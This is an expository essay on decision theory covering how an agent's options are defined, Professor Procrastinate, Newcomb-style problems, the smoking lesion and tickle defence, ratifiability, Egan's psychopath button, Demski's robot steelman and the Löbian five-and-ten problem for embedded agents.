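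Koon thinks the three requirements appeal to people because they want options to be transparent, so that nobody is mistaken about which options she has. No account can achieve this if options depend on abilities and abilities depend on what happens in the next second. Koon therefore counts bodily movements as options, and proposes that an option is a complete combination of the smallest movements, physical or mental, that the agent can control. Jane would choose among ways of moving her legs, and reaching the far bank would be a possible result. This would reduce mistakes about options, but an agent with a numb leg would still need something like Pollock's allowance for failure. Koon reports that Hedden himself has given up the requirement of belief because he couldn't see how decision theory could handle uncertainty about one's own options. Someone who correctly believes she can walk a tightrope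 across a canyon may still be sensible to stay off it if she isn't certain.

### Schwarz's labels

The agent's options also need the right amount of detail. David Lewis defined them as the most detailed propositions that the agent can make true at will, with the condition that they exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Schwarz, in *What are our options? (again)*, tests this on Bob, who thinks that a button is probably a light switch, which it is. If Bob can press the button, he can also make it true that he presses a button that is a light switch. This proposition is more detailed, so under Lewis's definition it replaces the simpler one as an option. But then all of Bob's options imply that the button is a light switch. Because they don't cover the possibility that it isn't, they fail Lewis's other condition, and Bob ends up with no options.

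Saying that an agent chooses only intentions or decisions doesn't solve the problem of detail. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) uses an example from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, in which a marksman adjusts his aim as the wind picks up, choosing among thousands of slightly different positions of his joints. "He decides to hit the target" describes all of these choices equally well, while "He decides to set his joints in exactly this position" describes only one, which the marksman doesn't know he is choosing. Nobody would call him irrational for failing to win a prize offered for one exact position.

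Schwarz's argument has two main premises. The first is that an agent's options must distinguish every choice open to it. The second is that the agent must be able to become certain that it has taken an option merely by deciding to. He admits he can't prove the first and relies on its intuitive appeal. The second follows from standard models of deliberation but is easier to dispute, because people are rarely certain of anything. Decisions seem to fail it too, because a person can be unsure what she has decided, whether she has really decided it, and whether she has the willpower to decide it at all.

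Jeffrey, who also distinguished choosing an act from performing it, proposed treating a choice as a gamble. If a robot's signal for moving left works 80 per cent of the time, its option is to move left with probability 0.8 and stay put with probability 0.2. Schwarz likes the idea but points out that it doesn't explain where the probabilities come from. If the robot learns that the floor may be slippery, the probabilities might change to 50–50, and the robot needs some way to work this out.

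Schwarz's solution is to give each signal a label in the agent's own system of beliefs, which he calls a "virtual" option proposition. A label X* makes no claim about the world, not even "I move left" or "I send current down the red wire". When the robot chooses X*, it becomes certain of X*, but this can't make it certain of anything false. It learns by observation what tends to happen when it chooses X*, and under what conditions. There can also be as many labels as the marksman has positions. In Schwarz's view, people deliberate in a similar way, and everyday descriptions such as "eat a berry" are a harmless shorthand when failure is unlikely or wouldn't affect the choice.

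Schwarz, in *The Mystery of Agency*, gives another reason to design the robot so that it never doubts which labels it can choose. If it doubted that it could choose X*, it would have to consider whether to try to choose X*, and it would then face the same doubt about whether it could try. The robot is certain because it was designed that way for convenience, not because it has special insight into itself.

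Demons are still a problem for this view. Suppose a demon notices which way an agent is about to turn and makes it decide to turn the other way. An agent with good reason to turn left will then decide to turn right. Schwarz responds by restricting decision theory to agents that have full control over their decisions. He also mentions an agent that only suspects that a demon would kill it if it were about to decide to turn left. If it does decide to turn left, there was no such demon, so the expected utility of deciding to turn left doesn't include the danger. This is the same mistake as Jane's about the creek, but with a decision in place of an act.

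These difficulties limit the view's usefulness to an agent that is wrong about its algorithm. The view is well suited to interference after the decision, but it assumes that the decision process works. If a worn relay sometimes blocks the robot's signals, the robot can learn how often each label leads to the intended movement and choose accordingly. But a flipped bit in the robot's reasoning can change which label it chooses, much as the demon does, and the robot can't correct for this by comparing its labels more carefully.

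### Professor Procrastinate

An agent's own later choices can also come between its decision and the result. In 1986, Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. He has the time and the ability, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. That would be the worst outcome, because if he declined, someone else could write the review.

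Actualists hold that the professor ought to decline the invitation because of what would actually happen if he accepted. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action open to him, and only his own future choices would prevent him from completing it. But if he takes the possibilist's advice and then behaves as predicted, he brings about the worst outcome. The actualist, on the other hand, seems to let him use a vice as an excuse for avoiding work he could do.

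Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, also hold that the professor ought to accept and write. They argue that he can still do everything he ought to, because if he did accept and write, it would no longer be true that he should have declined. Hedden replies that this works only if what the professor ought to do depends on what would in fact be best. If it depends on his beliefs, nothing he does next will change what he believes now, so he has two instructions that he can't follow together.

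If only decisions are options, the conflict disappears. "Accept and write" is a course of action spread over weeks, and the professor can't choose all of it now. He can decide to decline, or decide to accept and leave the writing for later. On Bratman's view, he can't decide to accept and write if he is sure he won't carry it out. Suppose a finished review is worth 10, declining is worth 4, and accepting without writing is worth 0. If he thinks he would write the review with probability p after accepting, deciding to accept is worth 10p, so he should accept only if p is above 0.4. This resembles the actualist's answer, but it depends on what he expects to do rather than what he would actually do.

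Hedden denies that this lets the professor off too lightly. The professor may deserve criticism for being weak-willed, for past laziness that has given him a false but reasonable belief about himself, or for believing without good evidence that he will fail. But if he has good but misleading evidence that he is weak-willed, and that evidence doesn't result from earlier irrationality, Hedden thinks he can decline without being irrational in any way.

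### When hedging is acceptable

Planning around one's own weakness sometimes looks like a bad excuse. In *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, Schwenkler and Bierson discuss two cases from the philosopher Stephen White. In one, Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets, reasons that he will almost certainly reveal a friend's embarrassing secret eventually, so he may as well do it now, when he can gain from it. In the other, it would be nice to call your mother on Mother's Day, but you usually end up saying something cruel when you call, so you send a card. Both people "hedge": they settle for less than the ideal because they expect not to live up to it. Schwenkler and Bierson find the card reasonable and Pierre's betrayal plainly wrong.

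They explain the difference with a distinction from Elizabeth Anscombe. Some considerations are about good or bad results, as when someone tells you not to move a box because the shelf would fall. Others, which Anscombe calls *logoi*, limit what you may consider doing. If a chess player has already moved her king, she can't castle, and it is pointless to tell her that castling would save her queen. Promises, rights and duties of loyalty work the same way.

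The Mother's Day call is meant to make your mother happy. If you expect to be cruel, the call is more likely to hurt her, so you have less reason to make it. Pierre's duty to his friend doesn't depend on the likely results, so the prospect of a later betrayal doesn't weaken it. Schwenkler and Bierson use the same distinction to change people's judgements about a case by changing its details. If a friend invites you to a wedding and you expect to be too afraid to board the plane, you may reasonably decline. But if you have already promised to go, you can't justify going to an equally attractive party nearby instead by saying that you would probably have stayed at home anyway.

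Their position is a moderate form of actualism. Professor Procrastinate may decline the invitation because he expects to fail, but if he has already accepted, he may not abandon the review for a more interesting project that he is more likely to finish. They also hold that it doesn't matter whose weakness is involved. If you may not steal something small to keep yourself from stealing something larger later, you may not do it to stop another thief either. They criticise White and Berislav Marušić for sometimes letting people take other people's faults into account but not their own.

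The constraints have exceptions. Suppose you have promised to attend a friend's anniversary party and then learn that it will be in a casino, where you might relapse into gambling and ruin your family. Schwenkler and Bierson think it is permissible to stay away. This is sensible, but their distinction doesn't settle how serious a risk must be to override a promise. They rely on judgements about cases, which they expect readers to share.

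If they are right about Pierre, an agent can't judge its intentions only by their likely results. Suppose Pierre is right about himself, and betraying his friend early would do no more harm than doing it late. Under SilasBarta's rule, he should then betray his friend now and take the profit, unless he counts keeping faith in the meantime as part of an outcome's value. In practice, Yudkowsky's rule against cheating "even when" it would help resembles one of Anscombe's constraints, but he justifies adopting it by its results.

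### The best plan to follow and the best plan to adopt

Epistemologists have found the same gap when studying belief. Miriam Schoenfield's *Bridging Rationality and Accuracy* and Robert Steel's *Anticipating Failure and Avoiding It* discuss thinkers who may misapply their own plans for forming beliefs. For such a thinker, the best plan to adopt may not be the one that would be best if followed perfectly.

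Suppose a tired pharmacist has to work out whether a dose is safe. The figures in front of her determine the answer, but when she is this tired she gets such calculations right only 60 per cent of the time. She could adopt a bold plan, to be certain of the correct answer, or a cautious one, to put 60 per cent confidence in whatever answer she reaches. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a person's confidence in a claim and its truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If she made no mistakes, the bold plan's inaccuracy would be 0 and the cautious plan's would be (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. The bold plan is therefore the better one to follow.

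But if she adopts the bold plan, she will be certain of a wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, so its expected inaccuracy is 0.4. For the cautious plan it is

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0.6)² = 0.24

More generally, if she is right with probability r, the expected inaccuracy is 1 − r for the bold plan and r(1 − r) for the cautious plan. The cautious plan is therefore better to adopt unless she never makes mistakes.

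One can still object that the figures support only one answer and that she ought to be certain of it. This objection resembles the possibilist's claim that the professor ought to accept and write. It describes the best she could do, but she can't do it just by planning to.

She may misapply the cautious plan too, because it requires her to estimate her own reliability, and tiredness may affect that estimate. If she believes she is right 90 per cent of the time, her expected inaccuracy rises from 0.24 to 0.33. This is still lower than the 0.4 she would get from the bold plan, so in this case even a poor estimate of her reliability is better than ignoring the possibility of error.

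## Whether an act tells the agent what kind of agent it is

The pharmacist could get the estimate she needs of her own reliability by rechecking last month's calculations, and the hiring manager could learn what she really looks for by reviewing the people she has hired. Learning from past acts isn't puzzling, but an act the agent is still considering raises a problem. Suppose an agent doesn't know its own make-up, and taking some option would be a sign of a make-up it wouldn't want. The option can't give it that make-up, which it already has or lacks. Should the agent count the bad sign against the option?

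### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), a dissertation on causal decision theory, calls it "Fisher's smoking gene problem". The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a shared genetic cause might explain why smokers get lung cancer more often than nonsmokers.

Suppose that half of all people have the lesion. Everyone who has it feels an urge to smoke and later gets cancer, and nobody else feels the urge or gets cancer. People with the urge smoke 90 per cent of the time, and people without it smoke 10 per cent of the time. Smoking is worth 1 to anybody who does it, and cancer is worth −100. If we learn only that a woman smokes, the probability that she has the lesion rises from 50 to 90 per cent, and if we learn only that she abstains, it falls to 10 per cent. An evidential agent in her position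 therefore values smoking at 1 − 90 = −89 and abstaining at −10, so it abstains. A causal agent uses a 50 per cent probability of the lesion for both options. It values smoking at 1 − 50 = −49 and abstaining at −50, so it smokes.

Critics of evidential decision theory think the causal agent is right. Abstaining can't remove a lesion, so the evidential agent gives up a pleasure only to avoid bad news. David Lewis called this an irrational policy of managing the news.

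### Eells's tickle defence

In the early 1980s, the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that evidential decision theory doesn't have this consequence for an agent that knows itself well. Suppose the woman notices her urge before she decides. She then already knows that she has the lesion, and the urge screens off the act, meaning that smoking would give her no further evidence about the lesion. She values smoking at 1 − 100 = −99 and abstaining at −100, so she smokes even if she follows evidential decision theory.

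Philosophers call an inner signal of this kind a "tickle". Not every hidden cause produces a feeling, so Eells relied on a more general signal, the "metatickle", a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires. As Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Eells assumed that a common cause can make a rational person perform an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. If she accepts this and knows her beliefs and desires, she can learn nothing more about the cause from her act, so her evidential and causal calculations agree. Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, offered a version of the argument that does not involve a common cause. People act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, so an agent that knows these has nothing more to learn from the act.

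The argument also applies to Newcomb's problem, where it leads an evidential agent to take both boxes. So it doesn't help people who prefer evidential decision theory on the grounds that its followers get the million.

Eells wrote in 1985 that evidential decision theory gives correct advice if the agent appropriately "monitors" its deliberation, for instance by knowing what it believes and desires (quoted in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*).

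### When introspection is unreliable

Now suppose the woman's introspection is sometimes wrong. It indicates that she has the urge, and it is right with probability r whether or not she has it. If r is 0.8, the odds that she has the urge are 4 to 1 before she considers what to do. Smoking is nine times as common among people with the urge, so supposing that she smokes raises the odds to 36 to 1. Abstaining is nine times as common among people without it, so supposing instead that she abstains lowers the odds to 4 to 9.

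| Accuracy of the report (r) | Probability of the urge if she smokes | Probability of the urge if she abstains | Evidential advantage of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 79 |
| 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 65.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.92 | 7.2 |
| 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.991 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With perfect introspection, the agent learns nothing about herself from smoking, so the defence works. But if her introspective report is right only 99 times in 100, the evidential agent still abstains, because cancer is so much worse than missing a cigarette. She smokes only once the report's accuracy reaches almost 99.9 per cent. If cancer were only five times as bad as smoking is good, a little over 97 per cent would be enough. So good introspection isn't always enough, and how good it has to be depends on the stakes.

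These figures also depend on the assumption that the urge influences what people do by some route that bypasses the report. If people decided only from the report and other things they knew, the report would screen off the act even if it were often wrong. With r at 0.8, the woman would give probability 0.8 to having the urge whether she smoked or not. Faulty introspection causes trouble only when something the agent can't see also influences its choice. The hiring manager is in this position. Even after reviewing every reason she is aware of, she may still learn something about herself from her choice of candidate.

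### The objections of Lewis and Skyrms

Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent never faces a problem like the smoking lesion, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also advise partly rational agents. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong their beliefs and desires are until they act.

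Huttegger replies that causal decision theory is also demanding, because an agent has to weigh all the relevant hypotheses about what causes what. He argues that to judge which theory is the better guide, we should compare the best version of each, and that whether people can follow them is a separate matter. Following Robert Stalnaker, he adds that people can have unconscious beliefs about their unconscious beliefs, so an agent might have the self-knowledge it needs without being able to put it into words. This is a fair answer to the question of how the two theories compare, but it doesn't help an agent that may be wrong about its own algorithm, because Lewis's description of the partly rational agent fits that agent exactly.

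Brian Skyrms doubted that even an agent with full access to its beliefs would reach the conclusion Eells wanted. He modelled deliberation in Newcomb's problem as a gradual process in which the agent keeps checking which option currently has the higher expected utility and becomes more inclined to take it. As the agent becomes more certain what it will do, it learns more about its own beliefs and desires, and the link between its act and the contents of the box weakens.

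Suppose the agent starts out undecided, and thinks that the million is there with probability 0.9 if it takes one box and 0.1 if it takes both. One box is better by $799,000, so the agent leans that way, and the two probabilities move closer together. One box stays better only while they differ by more than 0.001, since the extra $1,000 is a thousandth of the million. When the difference falls to 0.001, the options are equally good. If the agent leaned any further, taking both boxes would look better and it would move back. For example, if the difference is 3.2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the agent will take both boxes, p settles at about 0.0003. The agent is then almost certain that it will take one box, but can't finish deciding. Only an agent that starts out nearly certain of taking both boxes becomes fully certain that it will take both.

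Huttegger responds that an agent shouldn't stop thinking just because two options look equally good. As long as its act is still evidence about what is in the box, it has more to learn about itself. In his model, the agent continues to explore its own attitudes at the point where Skyrms's agent stops, and the link between the act and the box's contents weakens further. The agent may therefore lean towards taking one box at first but end up certain that it will take both. The result holds for many ways of filling in the model's details.

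Huttegger's argument depends heavily on the assumption that the link always disappears in the end, and he accepts that it may not. An agent might reasonably believe that the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent can discover by reflection. Such an agent doesn't see itself as acting with what he calls integrity, which requires that its choice depend only on its beliefs, its desires and the decision rule it endorses. It may end up taking one box. In his view, evidential and causal decision theory conflict only for agents like this, who expect not to be fully effective. He adds that a causal agent in the same position deserves little credit for taking both boxes, because it doesn't believe that its own reasons determine its choice and so may choose correctly for the wrong reasons.

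### Jeffrey's ratifiability

Jeffrey was also unhappy that his own theory recommended one box, and suggested another way to avoid it. An agent should make only choices that it would still endorse on the supposition that it had made them. A choice of A is "ratifiable" if, for every alternative B,

EU(perform A | chose A) ≥ EU(perform B | chose A)

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 90 per cent accurate. If the agent has chosen one box, the million is there with probability 0.9, so taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $901,000. Choosing one box is therefore not ratifiable. If the agent has chosen both, the million is there with probability 0.1, so taking one box is worth $100,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. Choosing both is therefore ratifiable. In the smoking lesion problem, choosing to smoke is evidence of the lesion, but that evidence is the same whether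 or not the agent then smokes. Smoking is better by 1 whichever option the agent has chosen, so only choosing to smoke is ratifiable.

The ratifiability test separates what a choice reveals from what an act brings about by distinguishing between choosing an act and performing it. The agent has to consider choosing one box but then taking both, which could happen only if something interfered after the decision, such as a faulty arm. The result depends on what the predictor foresees. If she foresees the act, faults included, an agent that chose one box but took both would find the opaque box empty. With a perfect predictor of this kind, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, so choosing one box becomes ratifiable and choosing both does not. The test also has a problem with an agent that never slips. Such an agent gives probability zero to performing an act it didn't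 choose, and ordinary conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero.

Some problems have no ratifiable choice and others have more than one, so Jeffrey's test can rule out options but can't always determine what the agent should do.

### Egan's psychopath button

In 2007, the philosopher Andy Egan published a case in which an act gives the agent evidence about what the act would cause. Paul can press a button that will kill every psychopath. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button.

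Suppose pressing the button is worth 10 to Paul if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He currently expects not to press, and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that he is a psychopath. A causal agent values pressing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, so it presses. If the probability that Paul is a psychopath given that he presses is 0.95, an evidential agent values pressing at 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 100 = −94.5, so it doesn't press. Egan thought pressing was clearly irrational, and that causal decision theory was therefore wrong.

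The smoking lesion seemed to show that an agent should ignore what its act reveals about it, while the button seems to show that it shouldn't. The difference is that smoking is better by the same amount whether or not a person has the lesion, whereas pressing is good for a non-psychopath and fatal for a psychopath. Both cases depend on the agent not fully knowing what kind of agent it is. If Paul were certain that he wasn't a psychopath, both theories would imply that he should press.

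*On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* argues that Egan judges the act on a different description of the case from the one the causal agent uses. Paul decides to press the button while confident that he isn't a psychopath, and Egan then criticises him on the assumption that he probably is. But the paper accepts that causal decision theory can recommend acts that look bad as soon as the agent decides on them. This is a problem because deciding to do something means forming an intention, and Paul would have reason to drop his immediately.

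Another reply is that Paul hasn't finished deliberating. According to Huttegger, the philosopher James Joyce holds that a rational choice must use all available information, including what the agent learns from its own inclinations. As Paul becomes more inclined to press, he should become more worried about what he is. With these payoffs, pressing is worse than not pressing once the probability that he is a psychopath exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. But if he decides against pressing, he will again be confident that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing will look better, so neither choice is ratifiable. Schwarz calls this an unstable decision problem and describes the natural idea that Paul ought to be in a state of indecision. If the probability that he is a psychopath is 0.95 given that he presses and 0.01 given that he doesn't, he should be about 8.6 per cent inclined to press, the point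 at which the two options are equally good.

This removes the recommendation to press, though perhaps not in the way Egan wanted. At the point of indecision, pressing is no worse than not pressing, so a causal agent can't criticise Paul if he presses the button. People who share Egan's intuition think pressing would be a terrible mistake.

Bales (2020) instead argues that the objection fails if options are intentions and Bratman is right that people can't form intentions they believe would be ineffective. This might help Paul. If he expects to abandon the intention to press as soon as he forms it, he can't form it, just as someone in Kavka's puzzle can't intend to drink the toxin. Deciding to press would then not be one of his options. This defence doesn't cover an agent that acts instantly on its decisions, since such an agent has no time to change its mind.

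Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute causal decision theory, Egan's cases, including the button, don't either. But an agent that has decided to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem is still glad to have the extra $1,000, even though it expects the opaque box to be empty, whereas Paul wishes he hadn't decided to press the button once he has. Causal decision theorists can treat the empty box as bad luck, but Paul's regret is harder to dismiss.

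The case has prompted repairs to both causal and evidential decision theory. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019) describes several modified versions of causal decision theory, but argues that the original doesn't need them. *Egan and Agents* proposes a test for when evidential decision theory is misleading, and recommends that in those cases the agent calculate as if the bad feature were equally likely whatever the agent did. In the smoking lesion problem, this gives the same answer as causal decision theory.

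### Demski's robots

All these arguments assume that an agent could face the smoking lesion problem. Abram Demski's *Smoking Lesion Steelman* begins by denying this for the usual version, in which people with the lesion smoke more often than others. If everybody follows evidential decision theory and knows the set-up, hardly anyone will smoke, with or without the lesion, so the figures of 90 and 10 per cent could describe only a population that decides in some other way. Demski notes that Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, found a similar fault in another of Egan's cases, in which a lesion makes people attempt murder and also makes them miss.

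A "steelman" is the strongest version of an argument, and Demski wanted a version of the lesion problem that evidential agents could actually face. His agents are robots with an epistemic module, which holds the robot's beliefs about the world, and a separate decision module, which uses those beliefs and the robot's utility function to value each option. The robots can't read their own source code, and the epistemic module doesn't know the utility function. It also can't observe the decision module at work, which blocks the tickle defence. So although a robot uses its utility function in every decision, it can learn what that function is only from its own actions.

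There are two types of robot, in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10, and the others value it at −1 because cigarettes cost money. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. All robots value being destroyed at −100. The robots know all this but can't see the list.

| | The hunter destroys it | The hunter spares it |
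|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Non-smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |

Each robot also picks an option at random on rare occasions, so there is always some chance it will smoke. Suppose this causes robots that would otherwise abstain to smoke 1 per cent of the time.

A causal smoke-lover assigns probability one half to being on the list, whatever it does. Smoking is worth −40 and abstaining is worth −50, so it smokes. An evidential smoke-lover has to consider how often each type smokes. If both types smoked only by accident, smoking would reveal nothing about a robot's type, and the smoke-lovers would choose to smoke. But if all the smoke-lovers smoked deliberately, almost every robot that smoked would be a smoke-lover. Smoking would then be worth nearly −90 and abstaining nearly 0, so they would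 all stop.

A commenter on the post worked out the resulting equilibrium, which lies between these extremes. Smoke-lovers smoke 1.5 per cent of the time, 1.5 times as often as the others. A robot that smokes then has a 60 per cent chance of being on the list, and one that abstains has a 50 per cent chance. For a smoke-lover, smoking is worth 10 − 60 = −50, the same as abstaining. The hunter destroys a smoke-lover whether or not it smokes, so by nearly always abstaining it gives up 10 points and gains nothing.

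Demski thought that choosing a policy in advance, as in updateless decision theory, wouldn't help, because it works by returning the agent to a point where it knew less, and these robots already know nothing about their own type. One commenter suggested that the robots could all agree to become causal agents with access to their true utility function. But a robot that dislikes smoking doesn't know that it does, and someone replied that its calculation would count against the change because the new agent might smoke. The robot would rather write its own preferences into the new agent by hand, but doing so would reveal its type.

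### The problem with the robots' calculation

Another commenter argued that the robots' calculation is at fault, not evidential decision theory. The table gives a smoke-lover +10 if it smokes and the hunter spares it, but this can't happen because the hunter spares only robots that dislike smoking. The smoke-lover multiplies the probability that it is the other type by a value from its own utility function, so it makes inconsistent assumptions about its type in the same calculation.

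The consistent calculation uses each type's own utility function for the case where the robot is that type:

E[U | a] = P(lover | a) × E[U₁ | lover, a] + P(other | a) × E[U₂ | other, a]

The two types have utility functions U₁ and U₂, but neither uses its knowledge of which one it has, so both now calculate the same expected utilities. If each gives a probability of one half to being a smoke-lover, smoking is worth (−90 − 1)/2 = −45.5 and abstaining is worth (−100 + 0)/2 = −50. They all smoke, so smoking is no evidence of a robot's type, and no robot has a reason to hide its type. However, robots that dislike smoking lose one point of utility each time they smoke.

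The same commenter changed the payoffs to produce a case against causal decision theory. The robots no longer mind being destroyed. Smoking makes a smoke-lover happy but later terribly ill, so it is worth 10 if the hunter comes before the illness and −90 if he doesn't. The other robots lose 100 by smoking whether or not he comes, and abstaining is worth 0 to every robot. A smoke-lover that follows causal decision theory values smoking at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, so it abstains. A smoke-lover that follows evidential decision theory reasons that only smoke-lovers would choose to smoke, so if it smokes, the hunter will come and it will gain 10. It smokes and gains the 10 it expected, because the hunter does destroy it.

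A further reply defended the causal robot with a story about a sword that helps good people and torments evil ones. If a good person doesn't know she is good, and most people in her kingdom are evil, it seems sensible for her to leave the sword alone. The set-up rules out "tickles", so she can't notice a warm feeling as she imagines wielding the sword and conclude that she is good. The story makes the causal choice look reasonable on the robot's evidence, although an evidential robot with the same evidence would earn more.

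To handle both cases, Demski suggested that a robot should suppose it takes an option, update its beliefs about its type, and then, holding those beliefs fixed, ask how much better that option is than the alternative. In his own example, smoking gains 10 and abstaining gains −10, so a smoke-lover smokes. He thought the rule also gave the right answer for the changed payoffs, but the commenter showed that it doesn't. If a smoke-lover supposes that it abstains, its probability of being a smoke-lover is at most one half, so abstaining gains at least 90 − 50 = 40, against 10 for smoking. Demski conceded the point. Ratifiability does slightly better because it allows smoking in both cases, but with the changed payoffs it also allows abstaining and gives no way to choose between them.

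### Whether the result depends on bad design

Demski admits that his robots are badly designed, but defends them as a plausible extrapolation of the AI systems of the time and as a model of people who don't know what they value. Giving the epistemic module a view of the utility function would solve the problem, but the view would have to be fairly accurate. We can work out how accurate by applying the commenter's formulas to robots whose internal reading identifies them as smoke-lovers. Below 90 per cent accuracy, the reading makes almost no difference to what the actual smoke-lovers in this group do. At 80 per cent, for example, they smoke only about 2.25 per cent of the time. They smoke about 53 per cent of the time at 95 per cent accuracy, about 91 per cent of the time at 99 per cent accuracy, and always if the reading is perfectly accurate.

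One participant tried to find an example with a better-designed agent. The agent can attempt a mission that has an even chance of success and is worth 100 points if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails. It can first give up 10 points to run a computation that will change the probability of success to either 1 or 99 per cent. Running the computation is worth 34.5 points on average, and attempting the mission without it is worth −450. The participant thought an evidential agent might skip the computation because agents who attempt the mission have usually computed that it will succeed. The reply was that an evidential agent uses everything it knows, including that it hasn't run the computation. The participant withdrew the example and took it as a sign of how badly designed an agent must be before the two theories disagree.

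That seems too reassuring. Demski suggested that the theories would agree for an agent that could take account of every input to its decision, and that causal surgery removes the misleading links left by the inputs it can't see. His robots lack one input by design, but a person with an unnoticed bias also lacks one. The robots are special because their missing input is so cleanly separated from everything else. They also calculate without error, which an agent with faulty reasoning may not do.

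Such a fault can make it worth keeping the evidence that an act gives about the agent. Suppose that one trading program in 10,000 is faulty, and that faulty programs decide to sell everything one time in ten, while sound ones do so one time in 100,000. A program that is about to sell everything should then assign a probability of about one half to being faulty. If it stops treating the act as evidence about itself before comparing its options, it discards this warning and continues to trust its figures. If it applies Jeffrey's test, it compares selling with stopping for a check, assuming that it has chosen to sell, and stopping will usually look better. The program can do this only if the fault has not affected the part that makes the comparison.

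## Whether an agent can know in advance what it will do

The trading program could learn something from its own act because it didn't fully know its own code. An agent with complete and accurate knowledge of its code would learn nothing this way. But it could work out what it was going to do, and would then have to evaluate options it knew it wouldn't take.

### An agent inside its own world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game by pressing buttons and seeing pictures, so he can treat the game as a function from inputs to results and look for the best input. He isn't in the game, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy is an embedded agent, so her own choice is part of the world she is reasoning about. Since she will make only one choice, it is unclear what "the results" of her other options means.

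Their main example is the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money may take a $5 note or a $10 note. It should obviously take the $10. Suppose, though, that it is certain it will take the $5. An evidential agent values the $10 note by asking how likely each outcome is, given that it takes that note:

P(gets $10 | takes the $10) = P(gets $10 and takes the $10) / P(takes the $10) = 0/0

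This has no answer, so the agent can't discover that the other note is better. Such certainty is hard to avoid for a standard Bayesian agent, which assigns probability 1 to every mathematical fact, including what its code outputs. If it knows its code and its situation, it also knows what it will do.

A causal agent seems to avoid this problem, because it sets its act by surgery on a causal graph and never divides by the probability of the act. But the surgery needs a node that represents the act, and *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* points out that an accurate description of a computer contains many transistors and no such node. One can group some of the transistors and treat their behavior as the act, but this may leave out something important. For example, if some choices take so much computation that the machine might overheat, a graph with a single node for the act lacks the information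 needed to compare them.

People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who is sure she will take the $10 can still imagine taking the $5. She may think "I'd have to be blind to do that", but the $5 still looks worse, so the odd thought does no harm. Demski and Garrabrant worry about an agent that knows it is taking the $5 and has an equally odd thought about the $10.

### How an agent can prove its way to the $5

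An agent that reasons by proof can end up in this position without making any logical mistake. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and that has its own source code and the source code of its world. The program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10 when its time runs out. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

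The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that can express facts about their own proofs, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic. One might expect such a system to prove, for any claim, that if the claim has a proof then it is true. Löb showed that the system can prove this only for claims that it can prove anyway. In other words, if the system proves that a proof of P would guarantee P, then it proves P:

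□(□P → P) → □P

The box means "it is provable that". Now let P be the claim "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose P has a proof.
2. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is greater than 0, and takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the $10. In standard logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
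5. So if P has a proof, P is true. The formal system can prove this, because steps 1 to 4 use only the source code.
6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
7. The agent finds it and takes the $5.

The proof is valid, though it looks circular, since the agent takes the $5 because of the proof and the proof works because the agent takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call it a spurious proof. The agent will never see evidence against the proof because it never takes the $10. One reader of the *Embedded Agency* posts on LessWrong suggested a weaker logic in which a falsehood doesn't imply everything. That would block step 4, but the agent would still need a way to work out what it would get by taking the $10.

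The agent's self-model is accurate here because the agent believes it will take the $5 and makes this true by acting on it. Checking the belief against the agent's behaviour would therefore reveal no error. Heimson's belief that he is Hume, by contrast, stays false however firmly he holds it.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their program favours the $5, which it takes when it finds a proof. A fairer program would look for any proof of what the two notes bring and take the better note. If it tried short proofs first, it would soon find that the $10 note brings $10. But suppose somebody rewrites the world's program to do the same thing in a more complicated way. This lengthens the proof about the $10 note but hardly lengthens the spurious proof, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

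*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) shows exactly how the search order determines the choice. "UDT" is updateless decision theory. The agent in this model has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells it whether a given statement has a proof. For each act, the agent tests possible values one at a time and keeps the first one it can prove. If it can prove that it won't take an act, it can prove every value for that act, so it keeps the value it tested first.

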